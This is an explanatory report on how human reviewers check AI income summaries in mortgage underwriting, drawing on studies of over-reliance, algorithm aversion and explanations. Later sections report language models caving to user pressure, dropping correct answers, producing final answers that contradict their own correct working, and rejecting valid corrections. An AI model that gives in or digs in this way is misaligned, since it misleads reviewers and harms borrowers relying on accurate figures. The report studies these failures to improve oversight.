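More recent studies have timed people checking an AI's work. The closest to an income summary is *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), in which 66 law students checked whether debt-collection cases met seven legal requirements. The files averaged about 55 pages, and for half of the reviews, the students had an AI's findings, linked to quotations from the documents.

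Students with the AI were 25.9% faster, saving 12.8 seconds per requirement or about a minute and a half per case, and their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points. They saved around 30% or more of their time on facts they would otherwise have had to find by searching several pages, such as the date of the last payment. They saved only 7%, which was not statistically significant, when looking for evidence that the debtor had agreed to the debt. An AI summary may likewise save an underwriter more time on a thick file documenting variable pay than on a single pay slip.

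The time saving was larger in *FactReview* (2026), which tested an AI system that checks the claims in scientific papers. Reviewers using its reports took 24.8 minutes per paper, including time to read the report and check its evidence, compared with 95.6 minutes alone. They also found more problems. The researchers had generated the reports in advance, so these times exclude any wait for the AI.

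AI help can also slow people down. In the fact-checking experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people took longer with every form of assistance, which gave them more to read. Search results alone added the most time, and showing the AI's evidence or confidence also tended to add some. A bonus seemed to slow people further.

Checking can take up much of the time an AI saves, even if reviewers never reject a good answer. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reanalysed figures from GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks. Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt. If they reviewed every attempt, GPT-5 could make the work at most 3.6 times faster, however good its answers were. Redoing one acceptable attempt in ten would add 40 minutes to the average task.

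A narrow check can take much less time than a full recalculation. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) cites a case study of US food-benefit applications in which experienced staff took under five minutes to check income alone. In the queue example, giving the doubtful fifth of files a five-minute check instead of 30 minutes of rework would cut the average wait from 486 minutes to about 218. Mortgage income may take longer to check, so a lender should time its own staff.

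None of these researchers measured the delay caused by wrong overrides. To do so, they would have needed to compare cases in which reviewers overrode correct output with similar cases in which they accepted it. A lender with audited files and time records could make that comparison, but it would have to account for the fact that underwriters may override the AI more often on harder files, which take longer anyway.

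### When review is worth its cost

The accuracy break-even treats all errors as equally costly. If an accepted AI error costs k times as much as a wrong override, then, before labour costs, review pays only if:

u / c < k(1 − a) / a

As before, u is the wrong-override rate, c is the catch rate and a is the AI's accuracy.

| k | Limit on u/c at 95% accuracy | Limit on u/c at 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
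| 0.5 | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 15.8% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 52.6% | 10.1% |

In the earlier example, underwriters made 95 wrong overrides and 30 catches in 1,000 files. Their review lowered accuracy, but it would still reduce the total cost of errors if an accepted error cost more than about 3.2 times as much as a wrong override. For the 99% accurate AI, with 99 wrong overrides and 6 catches, that ratio would have to exceed 16.5.

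The value of k should be based on the errors that underwriters actually catch and make. If they catch many small errors but miss the ones that would cause a buy-back, setting k from the cost of a buy-back will make review look much more valuable than it is.

The cost of underwriters' time makes review even harder to justify. Suppose a wrong override costs an average of $500, an accepted error costs $2,500 and an underwriter's time costs $1 a minute. The 30 catches save $75,000 and the 95 wrong overrides cost $47,500, which leaves a net saving of $27.50 per file. Before counting the cost of delay, review is worthwhile only if it adds less than 27.5 minutes of underwriter time per file, including unneeded rework.

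An argument for more checking should account for rework and wrong overrides. In an example from Lijo's model, where finding an error takes five minutes on average, a reviewer who thinks the AI is ten times more accurate than it is loses 33.5 minutes per task, including time lost later to missed errors. A reviewer who thinks it is ten times less accurate than it is loses about 7 minutes. Lijo concludes that it is safer to trust the AI too little. But this assumes that checking never turns a correct draft into a wrong one, so the model includes the wasted time but not wrong overrides.

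The answer also depends on whose costs the lender includes. Suppose that adding the harm to borrowers raises the cost of a wrong override from $500 to $1,500 and the cost of an accepted error from $2,500 to $3,500. Then k falls from 5 to about 2.3. The catches save $105,000 and the wrong overrides cost $142,500, so the review does more harm than good overall, even though it is profitable for the lender.

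## Why reviewers overrule correct output

The underwriter who changed $5,200 to $4,800 had misread a pay schedule, an easy mistake, but did not look again even though the correct figure was on the screen. Researchers have studied several reasons why people keep their own answer when the correct one is in front of them. A lender needs to know which reason applies, because telling underwriters how accurate the AI is may do little for someone who fears being blamed.

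### Too little weight, and the same evidence twice

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied how 227 radiologists combined an AI's predictions with their own judgement. The radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Sometimes they saw only the X-ray, and sometimes they also saw the AI's estimated probability of disease, the patient's clinical history (doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or both. They estimated the probability that each abnormality was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers scored the answers against the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

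The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its predictions, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's narrowed by 18.3%, but they became no more accurate on average. Clinical history reduced their average error by 4.0%.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this by comparing the radiologists with someone who follows Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence. That person converts the probability to odds, so 25% becomes 1 to 3, and then multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often the evidence appears when a claim is true as when it is false.

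Suppose an underwriter looks at a June bank statement and thinks there is a 25% chance that a salary is paid every two weeks rather than twice a month. The AI has read the pay slip and reports that it is paid every two weeks. If the AI reports this for 90% of salaries paid every two weeks and 10% of those paid twice a month, the likelihood ratio is 9. The odds rise from 1:3 to 9:3, a probability of 75%, so the underwriter should keep the AI's figure.

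The researchers fitted a version of the rule that lets people give each source too much or too little weight:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(reviewer's own odds)

The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI's evidence (b) and 0.88 for their own (d), whereas a perfect Bayesian would give both a weight of 1. If the underwriter gave the AI's report a weight of 0.26 and their own evidence full weight, they would raise their estimate from 25% to only 37%. They would still think twice-monthly pay was more likely, so they would override a correct figure.

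The radiologists also tended to count the same evidence twice. Suppose 10% of the AI's summaries are wrong, and the AI gives one a 30% chance of error because the bank statement shows two deposits in June. The underwriter has noticed the same deposits and also estimates a 30% chance. The AI's warning adds no new evidence, so the chance is still 30% and the underwriter should leave the figure unchanged. But an underwriter who treats the warning as separate evidence will multiply the odds of an error by about 3.9, raising the estimate to 62%, and wrongly override the figure. If the underwriter also underweights the warning, giving it a weight of only 0.26, the estimate rises only to 38%, so the two mistakes can partly cancel out.

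Agarwal and colleagues prove that people who merely underweight the AI cannot do worse than they would without it, because they move in the right direction but not far enough. Counting shared evidence twice, however, can make people do worse than they would without the AI. To see whether this happened, the researchers grouped the radiologists' assessments by how the AI's evidence would look to someone who wrongly treated it as independent.

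| How the AI's evidence would look | Share of assessments | Change in average error after seeing the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no stronger than it really was | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, but too strong | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Error here is the gap between the radiologist's probability and the specialists' yes-or-no verdict. This gap averaged 0.22 across the experiment. The three changes almost cancel out when weighted by their shares, so the AI seemed to make no difference on average. Its predictions helped when it was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was uncertain.

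Clinical history probably helped because it added information the X-ray could not show. A cloudy patch on an X-ray might be fluid, pus or blood, and a persistent cough makes pus from pneumonia more likely. The AI's only input was the X-ray, so much of its output was a second reading of evidence the radiologist already had.

Open distrust does not seem to explain the low weight radiologists gave the AI. In a survey at the end of the experiment, only 16% of respondents thought the AI was inaccurate and 13% thought it was unlikely to help in practice. Paying some radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference. Moehring said in an interview (Krass, 2025, *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*) that the radiologists responded weakly almost entirely because they neglected the AI, whereas overconfidence was the main problem in a separate fact-checking experiment.

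The exact weights are unlikely to apply to underwriters. The radiologists saw only a probability from an image classifier, while an underwriter sees a figure and how it was calculated, and can check it against the pay slip. However, an underwriter who never opens the pay slip is in much the same position as the radiologists.

If underwriters give the AI too little weight, wrong overrides will appear across the whole team and across types of income, even where the AI is most reliable. A lender that stores the AI's confidence scores can audit the overrides of its highest-scoring summaries. If nearly all of those overrides were wrong, underwriters should have deferred more often. Double-counting would instead raise the wrong-override rate on correct summaries that carry a warning about something plainly visible in the documents. To distinguish this from sensible caution, the lender could hide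 the warning from a random half of the underwriters reviewing a set of seeded files. If those who see the warning override more correct figures without catching more errors, the warning is harmful.

### Having seen the AI make a mistake

People may lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested this in five experiments with 2,367 participants in total. In the first, 361 people acted as university admissions officers and used application data to predict how well business students had done. Before the main task, some of them saw how 15 forecasts by a statistical model, by themselves, or by both had turned out, while a control group saw none. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus on ten more students.

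People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster. The model was more accurate than the people in all five experiments, so rejecting it tended to cost them money.

The participants had to choose one source for all ten forecasts, which is closer to switching off the software than to overriding one figure. An underwriter can reject the AI's answer on one file and accept it on the next. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) found that people were much more willing to use a model when they could change its forecasts, even within limits. In the study, 288 people predicted how 20 school pupils had ranked on a mathematics test, after being told that a model's predictions were off by an average of 17.5 percentiles. Only 32% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 76%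 when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could replace 10 of the 20.

People allowed to adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles moved them by only 4.7 on average. They were more accurate than people given an all-or-nothing choice, because more of them used the model. In a later experiment, the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference to how many people chose the model.

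This remedy suits forecasts better than income figures, because changing a correct income by even $100 is a wrong override. A lender could let underwriters control something else, such as the notes that accompany the figure, but these experiments did not test whether that would have the same effect. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, a replication with online participants, only partly confirmed the result for forecasts.

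*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found in six experiments that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, though they gave both kinds too little weight. Logg and colleagues point out that other researchers often cite the 2015 experiments as evidence of how much people use algorithms in general, although those experiments measured the effect of seeing an algorithm err. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. A new underwriter may welcome the AI's advice at first and become wary after its first obvious mistake.

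*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence from a quiz tournament in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and chose AI teammates from a pool of 16 systems built on language models. In one part of the game, any player could interrupt a question to answer it, and the team could lose points for a wrong answer. Teams could mute an AI to stop it from interrupting. One AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it for the rest of the game.

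An AI's recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether its team would mute it. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting their AI teammates than they would have by leaving them on. Compared with the best possible timing, which teams could only have known in hindsight, 73% of the muting decisions came too late and 18% came too early. The early ones came almost ten questions too soon on average, in rounds of twenty. Gor and colleagues did not compare AI teammates with people who had made the same errors, so their study cannot show whether people judge language models more harshly than they judge other people.

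If this is the cause, override records should contain runs of wrong overrides after an underwriter catches an AI error or hears about one. A lender can compare each underwriter's wrong-override rate before and after a catch, but it will have to pool results across catches. At a rate of 3%, an underwriter would wrongly override an average of only 0.6 of the next 20 correct summaries. Fifty catches would give 1,000 summaries and about 30 wrong overrides, enough for the lender to notice if the rate doubled.

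An underwriter who has just seen the AI mishandle hourly pay has good reason to check the next hourly file more carefully, since AI errors tend to repeat. If the underwriter also starts wrongly overriding the AI more often on files with fixed salaries, they have probably generalised too far.

### Judging an answer by how it looks

Another part of the quiz tournament is closer to reviewing a summary. A team first agreed on its own answer. It then saw answers from two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and a written explanation, and gave a final answer. Over 1,440 such decisions, the teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, a randomly chosen AI was right 59.4% of the time, and the teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time. Always picking the better of the two AI answers would have scored 77.6%.

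These reviewers made few mistakes of either kind. When a team was wrong at first and an AI had the right answer, the team failed to adopt it 3.9% of the time. When a team was right at first, the AIs misled it 1.7% of the time. One reason the first rate is so low is that in about half of all cases the teams had no answer of their own or weren't confident in it, and they then adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time. An underwriter who has already calculated an income may be less willing to adopt an AI's answer.

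Teams under-relied on AI much more often when the evidence seemed to support their mistake. When one AI gave the same wrong answer as the team and the other gave the right one, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. Such cases must have been uncommon, given the overall under-reliance rate of 3.9%, but they resemble the first mortgage file, where the June bank statement seemed to confirm the underwriter's mistake.

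Agreement between the AIs also had a strong effect. When both gave the same correct answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, teams switched only 45% of the time, even if one of them was right. When both agreed on a wrong answer, teams that had the right answer abandoned it in more than 10% of cases, compared with 1.7% overall. Agreement is good evidence only if the two systems tend to make different mistakes, and two runs of the same model may not.

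Gor and colleagues had someone with tournament experience watch the recordings and note the reasons teams gave for their choices. Teams relied on agreement between the AIs in 54.8% of decisions and on their own knowledge in 35.0%. They cited an AI's explanation in 4.4% and its confidence score in 2.2%. Teams were sensible to ignore the scores, because decisions based on them were right only 52.3% of the time.

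Teams rarely mentioned the explanations, but some features of the explanations predicted which answers the teams chose. The researchers measured 57 features and tested how well each one alone predicted whether the AI was right and whether the team picked its answer. The best predictors of a right answer were a sound understanding of the question (76% accuracy) and coherent reasoning (72%). More superficial features predicted the teams' choices, including quotations (70%) and wording similar to the question's (66%). References to specific evidence in the question predicted both correctness and the teams' choices, so a preference for quotations is not always a mistake. The researchers did not vary the explanations at random, and an AI that quotes the question may differ from others in ways that also affect the choice.

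More skilled players were not necessarily better at using the AI. Teams with middling scores came closest to relying on it the right amount, while one of the strongest teams relied on it too little and one of the weakest relied on it too much. With practice, teams got better at telling which AI was right when the two disagreed, improving from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament.

The questions were designed to exploit the weaknesses of both people and AI, and the AI systems' accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%. The same habits could produce a very different balance of help and harm with an AI that is right 95% of the time.

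A lender can look for this cause by comparing correct summaries that differ in appearance. If underwriters override correct figures more often when the summary doesn't quote the pay slip or is hedged, they are probably judging partly by appearance. If so, they should also miss more errors in summaries that quote the documents than in those that don't. Checking both helps rule out the simpler explanation that the AI leaves out quotations when the documents are hard to read and everyone finds the file difficult.

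### Blame and liability

A reviewer may also override a correct answer because doing so feels safer for them personally. Experiments with mock jurors suggest, though, that people are more likely to blame a doctor for disagreeing with an AI.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged hypothetical lawsuits against radiologists. In every version of one case, the radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI, and 50% did when an AI had also missed the bleed. Nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had wrongly overridden it.

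*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) studied treatment instead of diagnosis. About 2,000 US adults each read one of four stories about a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose. The AI recommended either the standard dose or a much larger one, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was always harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with new participants, including a US sample from 2023. The table arranges both sets of US ratings by the dose the patient received.

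| Dose given | Did the AI recommend it? | Rating in 2020 | Rating in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Standard | No | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | Yes | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Nonstandard | No | 3.87 | 4.74 |

For either dose, rejecting the AI's advice lowered the doctor's rating by 1.22 points in 2020 and 0.42 points in 2023. Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries. The physicians also thought it less reasonable to reject the AI's advice to give the standard dose (5.31) than to accept it (6.03).

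These results suggest that liability encourages over-reliance by giving reviewers a reason to accept AI advice, but every story ended in harm and a lawsuit. In ordinary work, the chance of blame also depends on whether anyone discovers the mistake. Loan buyers mostly look for overstated income, so an underwriter who accepts an AI figure that is too high may have to explain it a year later, while one who wrongly lowers a correct figure will probably never hear about it. Lowering the figure is therefore safer for the underwriter, even though it may harm the borrower.

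None of the juror experiments measured whether fear of blame changes what reviewers do. The radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues offers a limited test, because the radiologists were reading old cases for a study and no patient could sue them. On average, they lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. Radiologists who were afraid of missing something might instead raise their estimates when the AI's was higher but refuse to lower them when it was lower. A model based on this kind of defensive behaviour fitted the data less well than one based on the two errors in weighing evidence.

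Fear of blame may make unneeded rework more likely. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% blamed the radiologist who had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, and 53% blamed one who had read it twice. Michael Bernstein, who worked on the experiment, told AJMC (2026) that a second reading takes more time but reduces liability for a miss. An underwriter who recalculates every income has a similar defence, but the recalculation slows the lender down.

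Fear of blame should show up in override records as mostly downward changes that become more common after the lender has to buy back a loan. Requests for extra documents may rise too. Other causes can also produce mostly downward changes. For example, mistaking two-weekly pay for twice-monthly pay always lowers a correct figure. The lender should therefore check whether the pattern persists across different kinds of mistake, and ask underwriters what happened the last time someone accepted a wrong figure.

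### When the reviewer cannot see how accurate the AI is

A high override rate may be reasonable if nobody has told reviewers how often the AI is right, although all four explanations can make overriding sound like the reviewer's failing. Suppose an underwriter working alone is right on 90% of files. For simplicity, assume that each file has only two possible answers and that the underwriter's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. The table shows what would happen in 1,000 files with two AI systems.

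| AI accuracy | Disagreements where the AI is right | Disagreements where the underwriter is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 180 |
| 95% | 95 | 45 |

When the underwriter and the AI disagree and nothing else in the file settles the matter, the underwriter should keep their own figure if the AI is 80% accurate and use the AI's if it is 95% accurate. An underwriter who believes the AI is 80% accurate when it is really 95% accurate will therefore override it in all 140 disagreements. That is sensible given what they know, but 95 of those overrides will be wrong, which is a wrong-override rate of 10%.

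Agarwal and colleagues do not rule out this interpretation, because they do not say whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a mistaken idea of how the AI worked. The radiologists had received a summary of its performance and 50 example predictions, so if they were misinformed, that briefing did not correct the mistake. The forecasters who rejected a model they could not change also knew that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, but that figure is of limited use to people who don't know their own average error.

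A record of past disagreements would be more useful, because it shows whether the AI or the reviewer was right each time. In the example, an underwriter who saw the audited results of 20 disagreements would find that the AI had been right in about 14 if it was 95% accurate, but in only about 6 if it was 80% accurate. With the 95% accurate AI, it would take around 140 files to accumulate 20 disagreements. Without an audit, the underwriter could review thousands of files and learn nothing about who was right, because the system would record each wrong override as a correction.

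These cases still count towards the wrong-override rate, but the explanation affects whom the lender should hold responsible. The lender can easily test it by giving a random half of the underwriters the results of past disagreements. If they had been underestimating the AI, their wrong overrides should fall by a larger proportion than their catches. If both fall by the same proportion, the underwriters are accepting more summaries without getting better at telling which are right.

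## How the AI presents and defends its answer

Past results can show underwriters how often the AI is right, but not whether it is right about a particular file. They have to judge that from the borrower's documents and whatever the AI supplies with its figure, such as a confidence level, an explanation or a reply to an objection. This supporting material can reduce both wrong overrides and missed errors only if it helps underwriters accept correct figures and reject wrong ones.

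### Stated confidence

Many AI products warn users with every answer that AI can make mistakes and that they should check the result. Because the same warning appears on right and wrong summaries, it gives an underwriter no reason to doubt one figure more than another. It can also hide a doubt that matters. If the AI read a salary from a clear pay slip and an overtime total from a blurred one, the underwriter needs to know that only the overtime is doubtful.

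An AI's confidence levels are calibrated if they match how often it is right, so that nine in ten of the summaries it marks at 90% are correct. But calibrated levels may not help underwriters find the errors. An AI that is right on 950 of 1,000 summaries could mark every one at 95% and be perfectly calibrated, but underwriters couldn't tell which 50 were likely to be wrong. If it instead marks 800 summaries at 99% and the other 200 at 79%, and those levels are also calibrated, the first group contains 8 errors and the second 42. Underwriters then know where to look for most of the errors, and have good reason to leave the other 800 summaries alone.

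Language models do not easily supply such levels. Ibrahim and colleagues note that current models tend to write fluently and confidently by default and cannot reliably express uncertainty. In MortarBench, however, self-ratings did improve most models' lists of transactions. Training may be partly responsible for the confident style, because it rewards answers that people like. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites evidence that people prefer answers that sound certain.

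The effect of marking uncertainty also depends on which part of the answer is marked. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes a large experiment that marked uncertainty for the whole answer, for the relations stated in it, or for individual tokens (words or parts of words). People agreed with the AI more often when they saw token-level marks, but according to the paper, such marks can increase acceptance without helping people detect errors. Marks on the whole answer or on relations made people less confident in their final answers. Marks on relations also led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches, but did not lead them to agree with the AI more often.

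Highlighting doubtful words in an income summary might therefore reduce wrong overrides but also lead reviewers to catch fewer of the AI's errors. A lender could check this with the same seeded-file test it uses for warnings.

### Explanations and source links

*In Search of Verifiability* argues that explanations are useful to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. For the borrower paid every two weeks, the AI might explain that the pay slip covers 14 days and that the year-to-date total equals 13 payments of $2,400. An underwriter can confirm both facts in a minute, and would notice if the pay slip covered half a month. The AI might instead write that a regular salary from an established employer supports an income of $5,200. That explanation sounds reasonable, but it would sound equally reasonable for $4,800, so it doesn't help the underwriter tell which figure is correct.

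In *From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), 284 people predicted either whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. A simple statistical model recommended an answer, and was right 76% of the time on income and 62% on reoffending. For some participants, GPT-4 added an analysis of how each detail, such as the person's education, might have contributed to the recommendation. The analysis made no significant difference to participants' accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance, whether they saw it all at once or piece by piece.

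Li and colleagues suspect that participants had too much to read, or saw the pieces in an unhelpful order. The content may also have been a problem, because GPT-4 did not know how the statistical model worked and the researchers had asked it to justify each recommendation. It could therefore produce plausible reasons for wrong recommendations as well as right ones.

In a second experiment, software selected which pieces of analysis to show participants. It first estimated the best answer by combining the model's recommendation with a prediction of what the participant would have decided alone. It then chose the pieces most likely to move the participant towards that answer. These participants were more accurate than most of the other groups, and over-reliance fell on both tasks. Under-reliance did not fall significantly compared with the other groups that had the model's help.

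The selected analysis often argued against the recommendation. On the income task, 51% of the pieces supported the recommendation when it was right, but only 21% did when it was wrong. Li and colleagues warn that someone could use the same method to steer people towards a biased decision.

An explanation can also increase overrides without improving them. In 2024 Schoeffer and two colleagues reported an experiment in which people predicted occupations from short biographies with an AI's help. When the explanations highlighted words associated with gender, people overrode the AI more often but did not become more accurate. Reviewers might also override an income summary more often if it gave an irrelevant reason, even if its figure was right.

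The law students who checked debt-collection cases were faster and more accurate when they had AI findings linked to quotations. This is the strongest evidence for source links, but the students saw the findings and the links together, so the links may not explain all of the improvement. A link also has to lead to a fact that settles the question. In the first mortgage file, it should go to the dates and the year-to-date total on the pay slip, not to the June bank statement that misled the underwriter.

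### Adapting to the user's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, varied the AI's explanations according to how much each person trusted it. Laypeople answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed fictitious patients. Each person worked through 30 problems one after another and saw the AI's confidence level beside its answer. After each problem, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

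When doctors initially disagreed with the AI, their trust in it predicted whether they would wrongly reject or wrongly accept its diagnosis. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% otherwise.

When a person's trust was 4 or below, the AI added a short argument for its answer. Across the tasks for laypeople and doctors, this reduced under-reliance at low trust by 13% to 31% and improved final accuracy by 10% to 19%. When trust was above 8, the AI added reasons why its answer might be wrong. Over-reliance at high trust fell by 10% to 23%, and accuracy improved by 8% to 20%. In both cases, the sum of the two error rates fell.

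Always showing the supporting arguments worked less well. It made doctors less accurate, and it made laypeople with low trust in a well-calibrated AI reject more of its correct answers. GPT-4o had written a convincing argument for every possible answer, including the wrong ones. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who saw many misleading arguments stopped believing any of them.

These experiments used a simulated AI, but the researchers also tested laypeople with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, that adapted its explanations in both directions.

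| Trust | Measure | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Correct answers rejected | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| High | Wrong answers accepted | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Low or high | Final accuracy | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Each condition had only 30 laypeople or 20 doctors. People who saw a supporting argument also had to wait 15 seconds before answering, so the extra time may have helped. In a separate test, a 10-second pause after the AI's answer reduced errors when trust was high. A message that the AI was "thinking", shown for 10 seconds before its answer, did not help when trust was low.

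A lender would find the method hard to copy, because underwriters don't rate their trust after every file or learn immediately who was right. The researchers tried five ways of estimating trust from people's previous interactions with the AI, and all were poor at identifying when trust was low or high. The method would also show two underwriters different arguments about the same borrower. For income figures, a lender can avoid this by showing everyone the calculation and any conflict between the documents.

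### When the reviewer objects

If underwriters can reply to the AI, a disagreement may end without an override. Suppose the underwriter mistakenly tells the AI that the salary is paid twice a month, the AI changes its figure to $4,800, and the underwriter accepts it. The file then contains the same wrong income as it would after an override. If the lender stores only the AI's last answer, this will look to an auditor like an AI error that the underwriter failed to catch. The lender should therefore also store the AI's first figure.

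Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give in to users. In a 2023 study summarised in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), asking "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers on average across ten models, including both corrections and new mistakes. In another study, described in *PARROT* (2025), models changed their answers in about 58% of cases, mostly from wrong to right. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), however, the models dropped about 42% of their right answers under pressure but corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong ones.

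Such differences depend partly on how much a model can write before it commits to a new answer. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked small models multiple-choice questions and then told them, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The table shows the results for reply limits of 96 and 1,024 tokens.

| Model and reply limit | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
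|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |

With longer replies, the models corrected far more mistakes, while the share of right answers they dropped changed much less. But these models were initially right only 66% to 71% of the time. If underwriters challenged all 1,000 summaries from a model that was right on 950 and changed its answers at the same rates as Qwen3-4B with longer replies, the model would correct about 22 errors and introduce about 129.

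Underwriters do not challenge every summary, so the result depends on how often their objections are valid. In the earlier example of 95 wrong overrides and 30 catches, if underwriters had raised the same disagreements with an AI that always gave in, the lender's accuracy would have fallen just as much.

Larger models are good at resisting pressure to accept a wrong answer when they can easily check the user's claim. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) pressed eight current models to accept wrong answers, with extended reasoning switched off. After three rounds of pressure, the models adopted the wrong answer in 1.3% of conversations about simple facts. On logic puzzles, the rate was 6.4% when one clue was enough to refute the user and 48.0% when it took 12 or 16 clues.

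Most of the concessions on hard puzzles came from models that could not reliably solve them. Models conceded 3.5% of the time on hard puzzles they could solve reliably and 35.5% on those they could not. At maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna solved nearly all the hard puzzles and never adopted the user's wrong answer. A single pay slip can settle a dispute about pay frequency, so a current model should usually hold its position there. Working out a year of variable hours from several documents is closer to the hard puzzles.

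Reasoning does not always stop a model from abandoning a correct answer under pressure. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes cases in which a model's working stayed correct but its final answer changed to a wrong one. An underwriter should therefore check that the final figure matches the calculation above it.

### Refusing a valid correction

The experiment by Yang and colleagues could not show whether the same models would accept a valid correction, because its users were always wrong when the question had a definite answer. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested both wrong and correct suggestions. On half of its questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggested answer was right. On these questions, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion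 came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. A test of sycophancy alone would have made Opus 5 look much better because it would have missed how often the model rejected correct suggestions.

Telling models to resist users tended to make them resist reliable sources too. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, found a similar trade-off when they trained small models to keep correct answers under pressure. On a fact-checking task, the trained Llama 3.1 gave in 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also corrected a wrong answer after seeing good evidence about 50 points less often. Training models both to keep correct answers and to correct wrong ones helped, but did not always remove the trade-off.

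The form of a correction also affects how often a model fixes its mistakes. All four models that Ma and colleagues tested corrected fewer mistakes on average when the evidence began with "I think" than when it appeared as a reference note. Qwen3-8B's correction rate was 53.7% with the reference note and 40.0% with "I think". An underwriter who has found a relevant document should therefore give it to the AI instead of describing it.

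### Three replies to the same objection

In the first mortgage file, the underwriter tells the AI that the salary is paid twice a month and that the income should be $4,800. The AI could apologise and change the figure, or it could repeat that the income is $5,200 and say that it is confident.

In a better reply, the AI cites the documents. It points out that the pay slip covers 8 to 21 June, that the two June deposits, on the 12th and 26th, are 14 days apart, and that $31,200 is 13 payments of $2,400, while a twice-monthly schedule could have produced at most 12 by that date. It then shows that $2,400 × 26 / 12 is $5,200. It also explains that a May bank statement with only two salary deposits would cast doubt on the figure, because a two-weekly schedule would have produced three, on 1, 15 and 29 May. The underwriter doesn't need to request that statement, since the pay slip already supports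 the figure, but now knows what evidence would justify an override.

The same objection would be valid in the second file, where the AI had mistaken twice-monthly pay for two-weekly pay.

| AI's reply | First file: $5,200 is right | Second file: $4,800 is right |
|---|---|---|
| Gives in | The figure becomes wrong | The figure becomes right |
| Merely insists | The underwriter has no new reason to keep the right figure | The underwriter may drop a valid correction |
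| Rechecks the documents and shows the sum | 13 payments support $5,200 | 11 payments reveal the mistake, and the AI changes the figure |

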